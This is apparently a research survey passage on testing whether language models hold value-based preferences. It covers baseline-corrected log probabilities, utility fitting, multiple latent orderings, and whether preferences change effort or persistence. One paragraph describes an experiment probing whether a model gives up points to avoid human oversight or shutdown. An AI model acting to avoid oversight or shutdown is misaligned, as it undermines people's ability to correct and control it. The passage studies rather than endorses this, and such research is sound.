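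Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) address a different problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Phrases with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub". If the listed answer is "whirlpool bath", little probability is left for it, and a wrong but more common phrase may score higher. Their solution is to divide an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, uninformative prompt such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of commonsense questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions.

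To apply these corrections to the points test, the researcher can run the same prompt without the numbers ("Option A1 gives points") and calculate

corrected score = log₂ p("best" | points stated, option) − log₂ p("best" | no points stated, option)

The score is measured in doublings, and in the example above it is 0.58 for A1 and 0 for A3. The baseline takes only 18 extra evaluations per word, one for each combination of the six label orders and three endings.

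The same division would fix the cloze test that Roberts and colleagues rejected. In the earlier invented example, dividing each name's final probability by its probability before the model read any points gives 1 for A1, 1.5 for A2 and 2 for A3. These ratios put the names in the same order as the points do.

A baseline with an empty input may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With "N/A" in place of the question, the model leaned towards "entailment", possibly because it treated the "N/A" as matching itself. In the points test, "Option A1 gives N/A points" might make A1 sound defective. A second baseline, in which all three options give 10 points, would help show whether the first is distorted.

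This kind of baseline cannot correct for competition between words that begins only when the prompt states the points. For example, "highest" may become likely after the 20-point option and take probability away from "best". Researchers can address this by adding up the probabilities of several words with the same meaning, or by comparing "best" with "worst" after the same option, since "highest" should take probability from both.

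### What a pooled correlation hides

Roberts and colleagues shuffled labels and values so that a label effect could not create a correlation between the probability of "best" and the points. A label effect can still weaken a real correlation. In an invented example, the labels A1, A2 and A3 give "best" probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and values of 5, 10 and 20 points add 0, 0.01 and 0.02 to those probabilities.

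| Label | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In every row, the probability rises with the points, so the rank correlation within each label is 1. When all nine cells are pooled, the probabilities rank from 1 to 9. Each of the three point values appears once under every label, so the tied values get average ranks of 2, 5 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 18/√(54 × 60), or about 0.32. It would be the same in the full experiment, where each cell occurs 12 times.

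This model barely passes the 0.3 threshold. If position also had a stronger effect than value, the pooled correlation would drop to about 0.10 and the model would fail, even though "best" would still become more likely with each increase in points for a given label and position.

The model would still be useless for choosing between options. Within any single prompt, "best" is most likely after A3, whatever A3 is worth, so the correlation averages zero across the six assignments of points to labels. The same nine probabilities give a correlation of 1 within each label and 0.32 when pooled. The pooled figure combines two effects that should be reported separately. Within each label, the probability of "best" always rises with the value, but changing the label moves that probability by up to 0.20, ten times as much as changing the value.

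Adjusting for a baseline removes much of the problem. If the prompt without points gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, subtracting them brings the pooled correlation to 1, while dividing by them brings it to 0.89. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction for open-ended answers. Comparisons within a label need no baseline, because the label is the same on both sides.

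The 0.3 threshold is a convention for effect size, so significance needs a separate test. One could shuffle the values within each label. Three values can go in six orders, so three labels allow 6³ = 216 arrangements. Only one arrangement is in ascending order for all three labels, which gives a p-value of 1/216, or about 0.005, from the same nine probabilities. The pooled correlation of 0.32 would not be significant with only nine data points.

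### Testing more than one pair of words

A model could pass with "best" and "worst" and still be inconsistent across other evaluation words. Reviews and league tables often put "best" near high scores and "worst" near low ones, and a model could learn those two associations without extending them to other words. The test would be broader if it also used "good" and "bad", which rate an option without comparing it to the others, and "choose" and "avoid", which recommend an action.

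The first four words can follow "A1 is". "Choose" and "avoid" need a different ending, such as "A1 is the option to", and any baseline must use that ending too. "Bad" only has to be more likely after 5 points than after 20, so the model doesn't have to treat 5 points as bad.

For each word, the researcher measures the change in log₂ probability from 5 to 20 points within each label and position, then takes the average. A pair passes if the positive word rises and the negative word falls, and if the shuffle test supports both changes. As with Models A and B earlier, the changes can be split into a part that follows value and a part that both words share. These figures are invented:

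| Pair | Change in positive word | Change in negative word | Part that follows value | Shared part | Right directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | +1.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Good / bad | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Choose / avoid | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Yes |

The average value part is a respectable 0.53 even though "good" and "bad" fail, so it is better to report how many pairs pass, along with the figures for each. The bottom two rows have the same value part, but "bad" became more likely as the points rose, while "choose" barely changed. The "choose" pair might therefore still fail the shuffle test.

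Changing "gives" to "takes away" directly tests for a link between approval and large numbers, which additional words can't rule out. If A1 takes away 5 points and A3 takes away 20, "best" should be most likely after A1 and "worst" after A3. Prices and ratings provided a similar check in the shopping experiment, as did losses in the gambles.

### Understanding the prompt or pursuing the points

A model could pass every test so far just by understanding the prompt. A football fan can read a league table and say which team is best without supporting it, and a model can complete "A3 is" with "best" because the preceding text implies it. A model shows a preference in a stronger sense only if its behaviour changes in a way that makes the better outcome more likely.

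If the prompt tells a model to maximise its points, picking the highest-scoring option isn't enough to show a preference, because the model may simply be following instructions. This problem arises in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, where the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The digit 3 is also the option's name, its value and the largest number on offer. The informative part of the design is a penalty attached to option 3, such as a period of human oversight or shutdown, with a length from 0 to 10. If a model switches to 2 as the penalty increases, it gives up a point to avoid something the prompt didn't tell it to avoid.

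Another approach is to leave out the values, so that the model can't read the ranking from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, 10 times in each order. For each model, they then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

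P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

By default, the method uses about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and checks the fitted values on pairs not used in the fitting. The fitted values predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with a quarter of triples if choices were random. In larger models, Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's fitted value from the model's internal activity while it processed that outcome alone. They conclude that value systems have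 emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

This is stronger evidence than the points test in one respect, because nothing in the prompts ranks a parrot against property rights for AI, so the model has to supply the ranking. However, a random program is a weak baseline. A model that consistently predicted what a typical person or AI assistant would say would also produce a coherent ranking. Coherence alone wouldn't separate preference from comprehension in the points test either, since 5 < 10 < 20 is coherent however the model arrives at it.

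*AI Revealed Preferences* made the choices more consequential by having 20 models carry out the task they picked. One experiment offered two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. At a given output length, models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference grew with the models' general ability, so a simple preference for producing less text or saving computation can't explain it.

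More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and the rate of cycles. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that had a strong position bias. For choices between occupational tasks, leaving out those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. More capable models may therefore seem more coherent on these tasks partly because they have less position bias.

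### One ordering or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) questioned whether a single ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and each pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and randomly assigned labels.

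If a model's choices come from a single ranking with independent random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All the models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

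A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such cycles. Suppose a model follows the ranking A > B > C in a third of its answers, B > C > A in another third and C > A > B in the rest. It will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A just as often, although every answer comes from a ranking without a cycle. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and allowed for random guesses.

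The best number of rankings varied widely. One was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, including the moral dilemmas for Gemma 4 31B. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for those dilemmas, and human judgments needed 2.6. When the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, mixtures of rankings usually predicted them from the rest at least as well as a single ranking did. Mixtures helped most with the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all with the jokes and populations.

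Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models had more than one ranking of them. Denver is 19th, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could resemble a mixture of rankings. In tests on artificial data, their method became less reliable with five rankings, so the highest counts are the least certain.

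These results are compatible with the 92% accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues found. A single ranking can predict which of two outcomes a model usually picks while getting the exact percentages wrong, and the stricter test detects those errors. Chawla and colleagues also tested different models, none larger than about 35 billion parameters. In the points test, the prompt gives the correct order, so a second ranking would most likely reflect the labels or positions. A model could clearly prefer 20 points on average while ignoring the points in 30% of its answers and picking the highest-numbered label instead.

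### Do models write better for an outcome they prefer?

A model might work harder to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first ranked outcomes for each model by fitting the same kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues used to the model's choices. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, grouped by species, nationality or religion. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

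The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's plain-language account of the work, a winning essay on bike lanes would pay for saving 60 giant pandas. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged each of the 8,400 resulting pairs of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

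Three further comparisons tested whether other parts of the prompt could affect quality.

| Comparison | Pairs won by the first, ties excluded | 95% interval | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome / less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Told to make maximum effort / not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" / told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
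| Harmful outcome / no outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | – |

The last column counts combinations of model and task. A preferred outcome produced no clear improvement in any of them, and the narrow interval is consistent with only a small average effect. The models wrote better when instructed to make an effort, which shows that they had room to improve and that the judges could detect it. That instruction also made essays longer and their arguments deeper, whereas a preferred outcome had no significant effect on any measured feature of the text after correction for multiple comparisons.

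Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger differences in fitted value did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. The effort instruction easily beat the baseline prompt, so the models had room to improve, but the preferred outcome gave no improvement over that baseline.

Most of the less preferred outcomes were still good ones, such as saving the lives of a lower-ranked species, so a conscientious writer might try equally hard for both. That can't be the full explanation, because even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models may also have recognised the competition as fictional. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes had an effect within the same story, and that the models' written reasoning more often suggested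 belief than doubt. But harmful outcomes might work differently, by triggering a reluctance that developers trained into the models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports one clear advantage for preferred outcomes where the gap in value was largest, but attributes it to the models writing worse for disliked policies, which hints at a similar reluctance.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Discouraging descriptions of a task reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. Writing tasks may also be unusual in leaving room for improvement. Before choosing them, Zhou and Ackerman strongly urged models to try hard on standard science, maths and programming tests, but scores did not rise. They did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

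### Evidence that preferences affect other behaviour

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a link between stated liking and effort. They told three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. They also asked each model to rate how much it would like a donation to that recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between the rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

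These correlations are imprecise because there were few recipients. With about 15, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. A model may also give up sooner on a payment to a political organisation out of caution, even in cases where it did not refuse. Persisting with a transfer is still closer to pursuing an outcome than completing a sentence is, because persistence would normally make the transfer more likely to succeed.

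In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for a completely random choice between two leisure activities, so a model with no preference should have picked each about equally often. GPT-5.5's picks correlated with its own ratings of the activities at about 0.8, and Claude Opus 4.7's at 0.68. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlations nearly disappeared. The models may have been choosing what they thought would be good for the user, so the researchers also collected ratings of that. Opus 4.7's own preference still predicted its picks after accounting for the user's welfare (0.44), while welfare added almost nothing (0.08). Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern.

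A model's preference can evidently affect which option it picks without affecting the quality of its essays. A pick selects the preferred option directly, while an essay can only make it more likely that someone else will deliver the preferred outcome. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

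A model may also produce null results like these because it has a preference but acts on it imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates what a model values separately from how it turns those values into choices, and tests whether the estimates carry over to other games and to standard preference questions. A simpler design for the points test would promise 5 points for a good answer in one prompt and 20 in another, without telling the model to collect points, and compare the quality of the answers. Telling the model to try harder in a separate prompt would show whether its answers could have been better.

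### Criteria for a value-based preference

The first five criteria test whether a model's ratings follow stated value, which they could do even if the model only understood the numbers. The last criterion tests whether the model also acts on stated value.

| Criterion | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Stating the points changes how likely "best" is after each option, in the order of the points | The differences between options are the same when the prompt states no points |
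| "Best" rises with the points within each label and position, and value has a larger effect than either | The order disappears within labels, or changing the label matters more than changing 5 points to 20 |
| The ratings follow value and not the size of the number | "Best" is still likeliest after 20 when the options take points away |
| Several pairs of evaluation words agree | In any pair, both words rise or both fall as value increases |
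| One ordering, by value, accounts for repeated choices | Adding a second ordering, such as one by label, predicts held-out choices better |
| The model does more to obtain the higher value, without an instruction to maximise it | Quality and persistence stay the same for 5 and 20 points, although a direct request for effort improves them |
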